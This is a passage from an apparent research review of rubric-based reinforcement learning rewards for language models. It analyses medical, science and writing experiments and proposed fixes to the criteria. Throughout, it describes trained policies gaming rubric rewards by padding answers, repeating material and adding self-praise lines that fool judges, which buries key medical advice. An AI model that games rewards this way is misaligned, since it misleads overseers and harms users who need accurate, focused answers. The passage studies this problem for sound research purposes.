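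Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, have a language model extract a value from the response and a program compare it with the correct one. For the creatinine criterion discussed earlier, the model would find the creatinine value in the response, and the program would check whether it equals 0.9 mg/dL. The model doesn't see the correct value, because it might otherwise report that value whether or not the response contains it. The usual advice is to put the facts in the criterion, but here the program has them instead.

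Yu and colleagues developed the method for questions about images. They also hide the image from the judge, which might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit a response that never states it. In their audits, both measures reduced false credit. They do not let the extracting model turn a complex criterion into "true" or "false" for the program to check, because the result would still be the model's judgment.

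That restriction limits the method to criteria about things like numbers, times, lists and positions in an image. A program can check a stated dose or count words, but it can't determine whether a paragraph was needed. The broad avoidance criteria that judges seem to apply least reliably therefore still depend on a judge.

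## What policies learn from rubrics made mostly of presence criteria

### Gains on benchmarks

Rubric training reliably raises rubric scores. On HealthBench, the best medical policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10. Their best science policy scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both used implicit aggregation, so these gains don't show how well a weighted sum works. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench grader, so part of the medical gain may come from learning what that model scores highly.

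Li and colleagues used a weighted sum with only positive weights. Their 14-billion-parameter policy rose from 22.8 to 66.2 on HealthBench. Another version, first fine-tuned on high-scoring answers from GPT-5.1, reached 69.3, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2. The rise looks especially large because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. The official instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scores 46.7, is a fairer baseline.

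These HealthBench scores largely measure coverage, since presence criteria carry about three quarters of the benchmark's weight. Li and colleagues call the improvement "balanced" because the scores for accuracy, completeness and communication rose together. But each comes from a subset of the rubric's criteria, so an answer can gain on accuracy just by stating more of the required facts correctly.

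Some gains can't be explained this way. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so padding doesn't help. On Arena-Hard v2, a judge compares each chat response with a reference response. Rubric training alone raised the score of Li and colleagues' chat policy on this benchmark from 5.2 to 65.6, while the official instruction-tuned version scores 21.0. Rubric training can therefore improve responses by standards other than the rubric.

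### Three medical runs

Three research teams have examined ordinary weighted-sum runs in medicine with measures other than coverage. All three trained on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, and two used the same starting model, so the runs are not fully independent. Each team used a different training judge.

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Ryu and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
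|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
| Training judge | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Doubao-mini |
| Rubric score | 29.2 → 42.7 | 22.6 → 35.7 | 26.6 → 32.1 (on HealthBench) |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 → 5,778 | 2,432 → 9,195 | about 3,000 → 11,700 |
| Preference without the rubric | Starting model on 78.4% of prompts | Trained model on 3.1% of prompts | Starting model in 66% or 94% of decided pairs, depending on the judge |

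The answers grew to about three to four times their original length. In Ryu and colleagues' run, they might have grown further without the 2,000-token training limit, because 9,195 characters of English is close to that limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. When the judges saw the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. In *rubric-free judging*, where they saw only the question and the two answers, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. (The published vote counts, which exclude ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.) On 304 of the 432 prompts without a tie, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The same three models judged both ways, so the reversal comes from what they were asked to assess rather than from a difference in ability.

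The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average ratings changed from the starting model to the trained model. The middle column is for the same policy on HealthBench prompts, and the last is for Ryu and colleagues' policy, which GPT-5.4 rated with the same instructions.

| Quality | Mahmoud: RubricHub | Mahmoud: HealthBench | Ryu: medicine |
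|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 | −1.13 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.90 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 | −1.65 |

Completeness is the only quality that improved in all three columns. The damage was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where answers became only 1.7 times as long and the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts that didn't end in a tie. This policy's HealthBench score still rose from 0.21 to 0.31 during training, so a policy can score substantially higher on that benchmark even when judges like its answers less overall.

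A weak training judge makes the outcome worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 points under the strong judge.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested policies on HealthBench's 34 physician-written consensus criteria, which played no part in training. The score on these criteria, called *appropriateness*, fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose. For a policy twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. It fell in all three runs at each size.

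Most of the fall in appropriateness happened early. The researchers repeated the smaller runs and scored them on 300 prompts every 50 steps. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 after 300 steps. A developer would have had to stop training almost immediately to avoid the decline.

Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, met neither of the two physician-written criteria, including the one against burying the referral. In an answer to another patient, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

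### What the longer answers contain

Policies gained credit during training mostly by adding content. The table shows the share of each category's weight that Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy satisfied before and after training with the strong judge.

| What the criterion checks | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a safety warning | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% |
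| Lists several items | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a particular fact | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Has a certain style | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no false statements | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Respects a constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The policy improved most on criteria for safety warnings, which it can attach to almost any medical answer. Among criteria about content, it improved least on those for particular facts, which it has to know. The compensation argument predicts this pattern, although the categories also differ in how often the starting model already met their criteria. Despite the added warnings, the rubric-free judges' safety rating fell slightly.

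Scores on avoidance criteria as a whole fell by 2 points, and in Ryu and colleagues' run from 40.4% to 37.2%. Changes this small could be chance, especially because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each set-up. It is safer to conclude that avoidance scores did not improve, while presence scores rose by about 15 points in both runs.

More answers passed the criteria on false statements, while the ratings for factual correctness fell. These results are compatible because the criteria are yes-or-no and the starting model already failed nearly two thirds of them by weight.

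Ryu and colleagues measured the added text more directly. GPT-5.4 checked whether each sentence was correct and whether the rubric made it necessary. Precision, the share of sentences that met both conditions, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. If sentences are of similar length, the correct and necessary text in an average answer grew from roughly 1,100 characters to 2,300, while the rest grew from 1,300 to 6,900. By this estimate, less than a fifth of the text that training added was useful. The true share may be higher, since GPT-5.4 could count a helpful sentence as unnecessary if the rubric didn't ask for it.

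Some of the excess was repetition. A user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a cough medicine for it. The policy answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then began again under the heading "Additional Note". It then added "Detailed Information" and "Detailed Medication Guidance", and recommended the same three antihistamines four times. Each new pass gave the policy another chance to meet a criterion it had missed.

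Extra text can also add errors to a correct answer. In a physics problem, a policy trained the same way correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then added a verification step that wrongly described the force field as conservative. A conservative field does no net work around a closed path, so the check contradicted the answer. The policy kept 2π and explained the contradiction away with another false statement.

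### Differences between domains

Medicine is the worst case of the domains researchers have compared. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score responses to 200 prompts from each domain. The four general criteria were whether the response deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without a rubric.

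| Domain | Starting score on the four criteria | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers starting model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The percentages exclude ties and pairs where the judge chose a different answer when the order was reversed. All values are averages over three runs.

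Writing is a clear exception. The score rose by at least 13.9 points in every run, and both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. This may be because the starting model scored lowest in this domain and had more room to improve, or because writing requests often call for longer text, but neither explanation is established. The result shows that a rubric made almost entirely of presence criteria doesn't always make answers worse.

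In dialogue, the trained policy scored lower on the four criteria, mostly because it lost points on the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material, but both judges preferred it more often than not. Users might well accept some padding to get a fuller reply.

In science, the other two teams also found less damage than in medicine. Answers from Ryu and colleagues' policy grew from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and precision fell from 41.8% to 33.5%. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 38.6% of prompts, compared with 3.1% in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar rate, 37.6%, for their strong-judge run. Both policies still lost to their starting models more often than they won.

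The pattern broadly matches the earlier edit tests, where merely naming an item raised scores most in medicine, but those tests don't explain why writing improved.

### How far to trust rubric-free judging

For the science row, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model in 90.3% of its decided cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2% of its own.

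DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. On a separate criterion about unhelpful or repeated material, it passed at most 1% of the trained policy's answers and 35–42% of the starting model's. It therefore usually ranked the longer answers higher even though it marked nearly all of them as padded. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, and that GPT-5.6-luna did not.

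The prompts came from ResearchQA, a benchmark where breadth is part of the aim. Ryu and colleagues tested their science policy on the same benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The judge preferred the trained policy on only 16.1% of prompts, even though coverage had risen from 48.3% to 64.4%. This result agrees with GPT-5.6-luna's, but both judges are OpenAI models and may share a preference for shorter answers. There may be no correct verdict, because a researcher starting a literature review could reasonably want the long answer, while someone with a quick question could want the short one.

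The judge's instructions matter too. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and were told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. Their scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, not the error rate. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. If 5% of a model's claims were false, an answer with 20 claims would contain one error on average and get a 5, while an answer with 60 claims would contain three and get a 3, even though the model was equally reliable in both.

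Counting errors is defensible because a patient can act on any false claim, however many true ones surround it. But the fall in rated correctness doesn't prove that the trained model gets a larger share of its claims wrong.

Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, so their low win rate doesn't test the effect of the wording. They tried a second set of instructions on other policies, but not on the policy trained on ordinary coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a better check. Its judges considered, in order, whether an answer addressed the question, suited the person asking and was accurate, and then whether it was needlessly long. They still preferred the starting model in medicine, though by very different margins. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model in 136 of 300 pairs and the trained one in 71, and had no stable preference in the other 93.

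The held-out physician criteria also need a judge, and the size of the fall depends heavily on which one. Three judges scored appropriateness for the same starting model and for policies trained in the same way:

| Judge | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the training reward. Its scores show less than a third of the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores show, and a larger gain in coverage (17.7 points instead of 5.5). A developer who evaluates a policy with a model closely related to the training judge could easily underestimate the harm.

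On these criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians' verdicts at a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria about how complex a response should be, at 0.45 compared with 0.57. But none of the three teams reports a study in which doctors or patients compared whole answers from the trained and starting models. In medicine, five judges from four companies preferred the starting model under two sets of instructions, so the direction of the result is well supported, but its size is not. Nobody has yet established how strongly people would share this preference.

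### Whether presence criteria cause the growth

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the numbers of factual claims and false claims both rose along with presence scores. To test whether these changes go together, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Comparing all the answers at once would be misleading because some questions are harder than others. The made-up numbers below show the problem.

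| | Presence criteria met, at three points in training | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 40%, 50%, 60% | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hard question | 10%, 20%, 30% | 4, 5, 6 |

For each question, false claims rise as the policy meets more criteria. But pooling the six answers gives a *negative* correlation of −0.54, since the hard question has both more errors and lower scores throughout. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to subtract each prompt's own average. If $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for prompt $i$ at point $t$ in training, the analysis uses

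$$\tilde{x}_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average for that prompt over all points. In the example, both questions then have the values −10, 0 and 10 for criteria met and −1, 0 and 1 for false claims, a perfect positive correlation.

The real correlations were weaker. Those for length cover 500 prompts, and those for claims cover 200.

| Within-prompt correlation with | Presence criteria met | Avoidance criteria met |
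|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answers tended to get longer and make more claims. They also contained somewhat more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met. The simplest reading is that the policy made more errors because it said more, not because each claim became less reliable. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where meeting presence criteria had a correlation of 0.17 with the number of claims and 0.07 with the number of false claims.

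This doesn't show that presence criteria caused the growth. Subtracting a prompt's average removes lasting differences between prompts, but not changes over training, so any two quantities that rise during a run will be correlated within prompts, even if they are unrelated. In the made-up example, both questions follow the same path, so the example can't show whether larger gains in criteria go with larger gains in errors. A stricter analysis would also subtract the average across prompts at each point in training, which would leave only zeros in the example.

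Even a correlation that survived this would have several possible explanations. Longer answers might earn more reward because they meet more presence criteria. The training judge might give long answers credit for criteria they don't meet. Or the policy might write longer answers for some other reason and meet more criteria as a result.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave too many faults unpenalized, though they say their analysis doesn't establish causation. As a next step, they propose changing the weights or adding targeted negative criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal mostly to adding up the verdicts. These explanations call for different remedies, and the three medical runs can't be used to tell which is right, because all three combined presence-heavy criteria with a weighted sum.

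## Training experiments that change the criteria

If the criteria are the problem, better criteria should help even when the reward is still a weighted sum. Researchers have removed avoidance criteria, increased their weight, added general criteria, and drawn new criteria from the policy's own responses. Most of these changes had little effect on padding and errors. The clearest improvement came from a single heavily weighted criterion, which the judge often misapplied.

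### Removing pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues tested what pitfall criteria contribute by removing them from the rubrics. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using rubrics that o3-mini had written from reference answers, and tested the policies on the other 1,000 conversations.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench-1k score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
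| No importance labels | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the pitfall criteria did not change the reported score. The researchers suspect that these criteria were too generic to penalize the mistakes the policy actually made.

The choice of test could also explain the result. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on presence criteria, so a policy that padded its answers more when trained without pitfall criteria would have lost few points and might have gained some. Removing the pitfall criteria also removed some omission penalties, which push toward longer answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of avoidance criteria. Measuring length, precision or rubric-free preferences would have been more informative, but the paper gives only the HealthBench score for these runs.

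Differences of a point or so may also be noise. Elsewhere in the same paper, a policy trained with o3-mini's reference-based rubrics scores 35.9% on this test, 1.3 points below the "all criteria" run. Using only the essential criteria has the largest effect in the table, a loss of 2.3 points, which one would expect from a test that rewards breadth.

### Giving avoidance more weight

Ryu and colleagues tried the most direct remedy for a presence-heavy rubric, which is to give its avoidance criteria more weight. They compared this with two other changes to the list of criteria, using the same starting model, training judge and medical prompts. The "win rate" is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

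| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate, RubricHub medicine | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | | |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| More weight on avoidance | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Criteria from observed responses added | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |

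Extra weight on avoidance raised the win rate on one test and lowered it slightly on the other. Answers stayed almost as long, and precision fell by another 1.3 points. Ryu and colleagues give one result per method, without error margins, so the differences between the altered rewards could be partly due to chance variation between training runs. But every policy trained on an altered reward lost to its starting model on more than three quarters of the prompts in both tests.

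The judge chose the new weights while grading each response, so this was not a clean test of heavier weights. It labeled every criterion as presence or avoidance and reweighted the avoidance ones. Its instructions said that rubrics like these invite padding, and that the penalty for breaking an avoidance criterion should be at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more presence criteria. The judge could not go below the listed weight but could go several times above the highest weight in the rubric.

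The judge was also told to consider how much damage this particular response had done, or avoided doing. Two responses to the same prompt could therefore receive different weights for the same criterion. Suppose a rubric has 90 points for presence, and two responses each earn 36 of them and avoid the one listed fault. If the judge gives the avoidance criterion a weight of 20 for the first response and 40 for the second, the usual weighted average gives

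$$\frac{36+20}{90+20}=0.51\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{36+40}{90+40}=0.58.$$

The second response scores seven points higher for equally good behavior, and GRPO would reinforce it more. Fixed weights would not add this noise.

Another problem is that the labeling rule counted a criterion with both a presence part and an avoidance part as avoidance, even if most of it required content. Raising the weight of the RubricHub criterion on offering safe self-care measures "without suggesting risky treatments" increases the penalty for dangerous advice, but also the reward for adding a section on self-care.

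The weights may also have risen too little. In the simple model of adding a sentence, avoidance weights would have to rise more than tenfold to bring RubricHub's break-even ratio of 10.5 down to one. Ryu and colleagues don't report the weights the judge chose or how often the resulting policy met its avoidance criteria, so a reader can't tell whether the extra weight was too small or had no effect on behavior.

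### Reweighting by importance

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a reweighting experiment with fixed weights. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and set criteria that called for needless tests to −1. Each criterion still had its own verdict, and the reward was still a sum.

Appropriateness, the score on the physician-written consensus criteria, was 25.3 with the new weights and 26.0 with the old ones, averaged over three runs each. The starting model scored 54.1. Coverage was nearly the same (32.0 and 32.1), and answers were slightly longer with the new weights (12,400 characters, up from 11,700).

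Assuming all criteria began with equal weights and no criterion had two tags, the change raised the critical criteria from 13.5% of the total to about 38% of the positive weight. The other 62% was still on ordinary criteria, which a policy could meet by adding material. The penalty for needless tests was probably too light to matter. It applied to only 2.6% of criteria, and if −1 was the weight itself rather than a multiplier, it was small compared with the seven points of an average criterion in the car accident rubric.

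A higher weight also changes nothing when all eight responses to a prompt fail a critical criterion. The experiment therefore shows that moderate reweighting toward important content did not repair this reward. It provides less evidence about criteria for what an answer should avoid, because most of the critical criteria specify what to include.

The researchers also tested clearer wording in science by rewriting each criterion separately in the style of ProRubric, while keeping the weights and the sum. On the four general criteria used to compare domains, the two policies trained this way scored 43.1 and 42.6, compared with 41.0 for the ordinary policy and 52.2 for the starting model. The 95% intervals for both gains over the ordinary policy include zero, so clearer wording recovered little of the loss, if any.

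### Adding general criteria

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) added universal criteria against excessive or off-topic content after noticing that models trained on checklists wrote wordy preambles.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* tested the same universal criteria by adding them to human-written rubrics for everyday prompts. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge compares chat responses with reference responses, the plain win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 52.4% to 53.8%. The changes are small, but they suggest that the universal criteria restrained length a little.

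In medicine, Ryu and colleagues added their two general criteria, on necessity and correctness, and answers became 8% shorter than under the ordinary sum. The win rate rose from 7.1% to 18.5% on HealthBench but barely changed on RubricHub prompts. The average conciseness rating given by GPT-5.4 rose from 1.14 to 1.85 out of 7, still far below the starting model's 5.58.

The criterion on correctness had no visible effect on correctness. GPT-5.4 rated the policy trained with it at 3.76 and the policy trained without it at 3.77. With the criterion, responses met a smaller share of the existing avoidance criteria (34.0%, down from 37.2%) and a larger share of the presence criteria (37.3%, up from 35.3%).

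One likely reason is that these criteria are almost impossible to meet in full. The starting model's answers average about 18 sentences, and GPT-5.4 rates 46.6% of their sentences as both necessary and correct. If sentences passed or failed independently, the chance of all 18 passing would be about one in a million. A judge that applied the two criteria literally would therefore fail nearly every response on at least one of them, and a criterion that all responses fail has no effect on GRPO. A lenient judge would pass some responses, but which ones it passed might depend little on how many errors they contained.

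The same two criteria worked somewhat better in science. The win rate rose from 38.6% to 42.5% on RubricHub prompts and from 16.1% to 26.6% on ResearchQA, and precision rose from 33.5% to 37.9%. The science answers were about half as long as the medical ones, which may have made the criteria easier to meet.

### One criterion with a large weight

A different general criterion had a much clearer effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added to the ordinary medical checklists a heavily weighted criterion on whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking.

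Before training, they repeated the edit test on the starting model's answers, using the new reward. The table shows how much the edits changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Ordinary sum | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +3.0 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.6 |
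| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.7 |

Bare names now earned less than half as much, and a needless test cost points. Leaving out the key recommendation still cost almost nothing.

The training results went in the same direction. Appropriateness averaged 34.2 with the criterion and 26.0 without it, and all three runs with it (33.7 to 34.5) scored above all three without it (24.3 to 28.4). Coverage did not fall; it was 33.7 with the criterion and 32.1 without it. Scores from a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also improved, from 14.4 to 18.0. So adding a criterion can help, even under a plain sum, but the gain recovered only 29% of the loss by the scores of the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 19% by those of GPT-5.6-luna.

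The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physician-written criteria that measure appropriateness. Part of the gain may come from training on a criterion so close to the ones used in the test.

They also examined how the training judge applied the criterion to edited versions of the starting model's answers:

| Version of the answer | Share that failed the criterion |
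|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7% |

The judge's verdicts changed when material was added to an answer but hardly changed when a key sentence was missing. It failed answers with harmless additional terms as often as answers with poor advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures and labeled as unwarranted 52.0% of those on original answers and 67.3% of those on answers that only added detail.

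The criterion thus improved the policy even though the judge was often wrong about individual answers. The judge's mistakes mostly penalized extra material, which was this policy's main problem. The same bias could do harm in a domain such as writing, where trained policies improved as they wrote more.

The criterion probably changed which material the policy added, as well as how much, because shorter answers alone don't explain the gain. Answers were only about 9% shorter with the criterion, at 10,600 characters. When the researchers instead halved the length limit under the ordinary sum, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1.

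### Pitfalls in mathematics

The most favorable result for pitfalls comes from mathematics. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each training problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, and had the model write criteria from the differences between the right and wrong ones. The pitfalls are therefore based on mistakes a model actually made.

In one problem, $x+1/y=3$ and $y+1/x=4$, and the student must find $xy+1/(xy)$. Multiplying the equations gives $xy+2+1/(xy)=12$, so the answer is 10. The rubric has suggestions for steps such as multiplying the equations, and a pitfall for expanding the product wrongly, especially by losing the 2. A student who solved the problem another way would miss credit for the suggestions but would not trigger the pitfall, because it penalizes a mistake without requiring a particular method.

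Xie and colleagues compared two ways to use these criteria. The first gives the whole solution one score. The second divides the solution into numbered steps and has the judge name the step each criterion applies to. It then compares each step's score with the scores for the same step number in other solutions, and the score affects only the words in that step. Both methods also reward the policy for a correct final answer. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model.

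| Criteria used in training | One score per solution | Separate score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 68.53% | 71.39% |
| Pitfalls only | 67.69% | 71.97% |
| Bonuses for unusually good reasoning only | 68.00% | 70.89% |
| All three | 68.96% | 72.53% |

With a separate score per step, pitfalls alone did 0.58 points better than suggestions alone, even though the average problem had only 1.3 pitfalls, compared with 4.6 suggestions. Pitfalls led on five benchmarks and trailed by four points on the sixth, Minerva Math. Each figure comes from one trained policy, so the overall lead is too small to establish that pitfalls are better, but avoidance criteria can evidently be as useful as presence criteria.

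With one score per solution, the order reverses. Pitfalls alone gave 67.69%, barely above the 67.26% that a similar method reached with no rubric. This may be because a single score for the whole solution discourages the correct steps along with the wrong ones. In Xie and colleagues' analysis of 1,000 solutions, 49.9% of the steps were correct in solutions with a wrong final answer, and 18.2% were wrong in solutions with a right answer. A mistake usually has a definite location, so pitfalls gained the most from scores for individual steps, 4.28 points compared with 2.86 for suggestions.

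There are several reasons to doubt that this result carries over to medical advice or essays:

- The reward for the final answer remains in place throughout. A policy can't make up for a wrong answer by collecting rubric credit from padding, at least not easily.
- The benchmarks measure whether answers are right. A reduction in mistakes shows up directly, whereas HealthBench could miss it.
- Mathematical errors tend to be local and checkable. A missing 2 belongs to one step, but an answer that buries its main advice may have no single faulty sentence.
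- The method needs clearly separated steps, which ordinary prose lacks.

Xie and colleagues found similar but smaller benefits from scoring steps in programming, where results can also be checked automatically. They did not test open-ended writing, and they list this as a limitation of the method.

### Criteria drawn from the policy's own responses

A rubric written before training can't list faults that appear only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of self-praise, where a response includes a line such as "The following advice is the most relevant" and the judge accepts the claim. Such a rubric can also miss useful additions. For a question about testing for carbon dioxide, a rubric might reward only the mention of limewater turning milky, so a response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same score as one that explains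 why the test is specific to carbon dioxide.

The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses. A second model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
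3. It turns these differences into new criteria with positive weights and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the responses on the original and new criteria together, and the reward is again a weighted sum.

The instructions tell o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two responses and to look for what separates helpful responses from those that game the system. Some of the resulting criteria credit a response for avoiding a fault, as in "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration." Others concern evidence, practicality or organization and could easily encourage longer answers.

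The paper also gives a mathematical motivation. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the average update that the complete list would produce, $g_R$ the one that the rubric produces, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1.$$

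The square root measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and the last factor is the total size of the missing weights. The less weight is missing, the closer the update must be to the ideal one. This supports adding criteria only if the new ones belong on the complete list and have the right weights. The result also assumes that quality is a weighted sum of criteria. If one dangerous recommendation ruins an answer regardless of its other merits, no weighted list of criteria can fully capture quality.

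The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics, then added criteria in different ways. The first column gives scores on human-written rubrics for separate prompts.

| Training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
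| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics alone raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but this gain disappeared after correcting for response length. Adding criteria drawn from comparisons with the starting model's responses raised the plain win rate by another 7.6 points and the length-corrected rate by 3.5.

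Criteria from comparisons helped more than criteria from single responses on both chat benchmarks. In a second experiment, with expert rubrics for science and mathematics, criteria from single responses raised the rubric score, but accuracy on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond fell from the starting model's 34.7% to 33.6%. Criteria from pairs raised accuracy to about 38%. Comparing responses gives the model some evidence about which features vary, whereas a model given a single response can mostly just elaborate on it.

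Padding may be easier to notice in comparisons with the starting model, because its answers are short. The previous policy's answers are nearly as long as the current ones, so padding stands out less beside them. Comparing against the starting model did give the better length-corrected result, but only by 1.1 points.

### A weaker result in medicine

Ryu and colleagues applied OnlineRubrics to their medical prompts, with the starting model as the comparison. It did best of the three changes to the list of criteria, but GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy on only 10.6% of RubricHub prompts and 22.1% of HealthBench prompts. The trained policy's answers averaged 8,736 characters, more than three times the starting length.

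The method mostly improved performance on presence criteria, which rubrics already improve. The share of these criteria met rose from 35.3% under the ordinary sum to 38.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met barely changed, from 37.2% to 36.9%. GPT-5.4's ratings rose from 3.77 to 4.05 for factual correctness and from 4.98 to 5.39 for safety, but the correctness rating remained well below the starting model's 4.90.

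Dilution may account for part of the difference from the original study. Its everyday rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria, so eight new ones would make up 43% of the list. RubricHub's medical and science rubrics average about 26, so eight new ones would make up 24%. The ordinary sum also did the most harm with medical rubrics, so the added criteria had more to counteract there. The two papers measured different things, too. AlpacaEval compares the trained policy with a fixed set of reference responses, whereas Ryu and colleagues compared it with its starting model and had the judge rate conciseness and relevance first.

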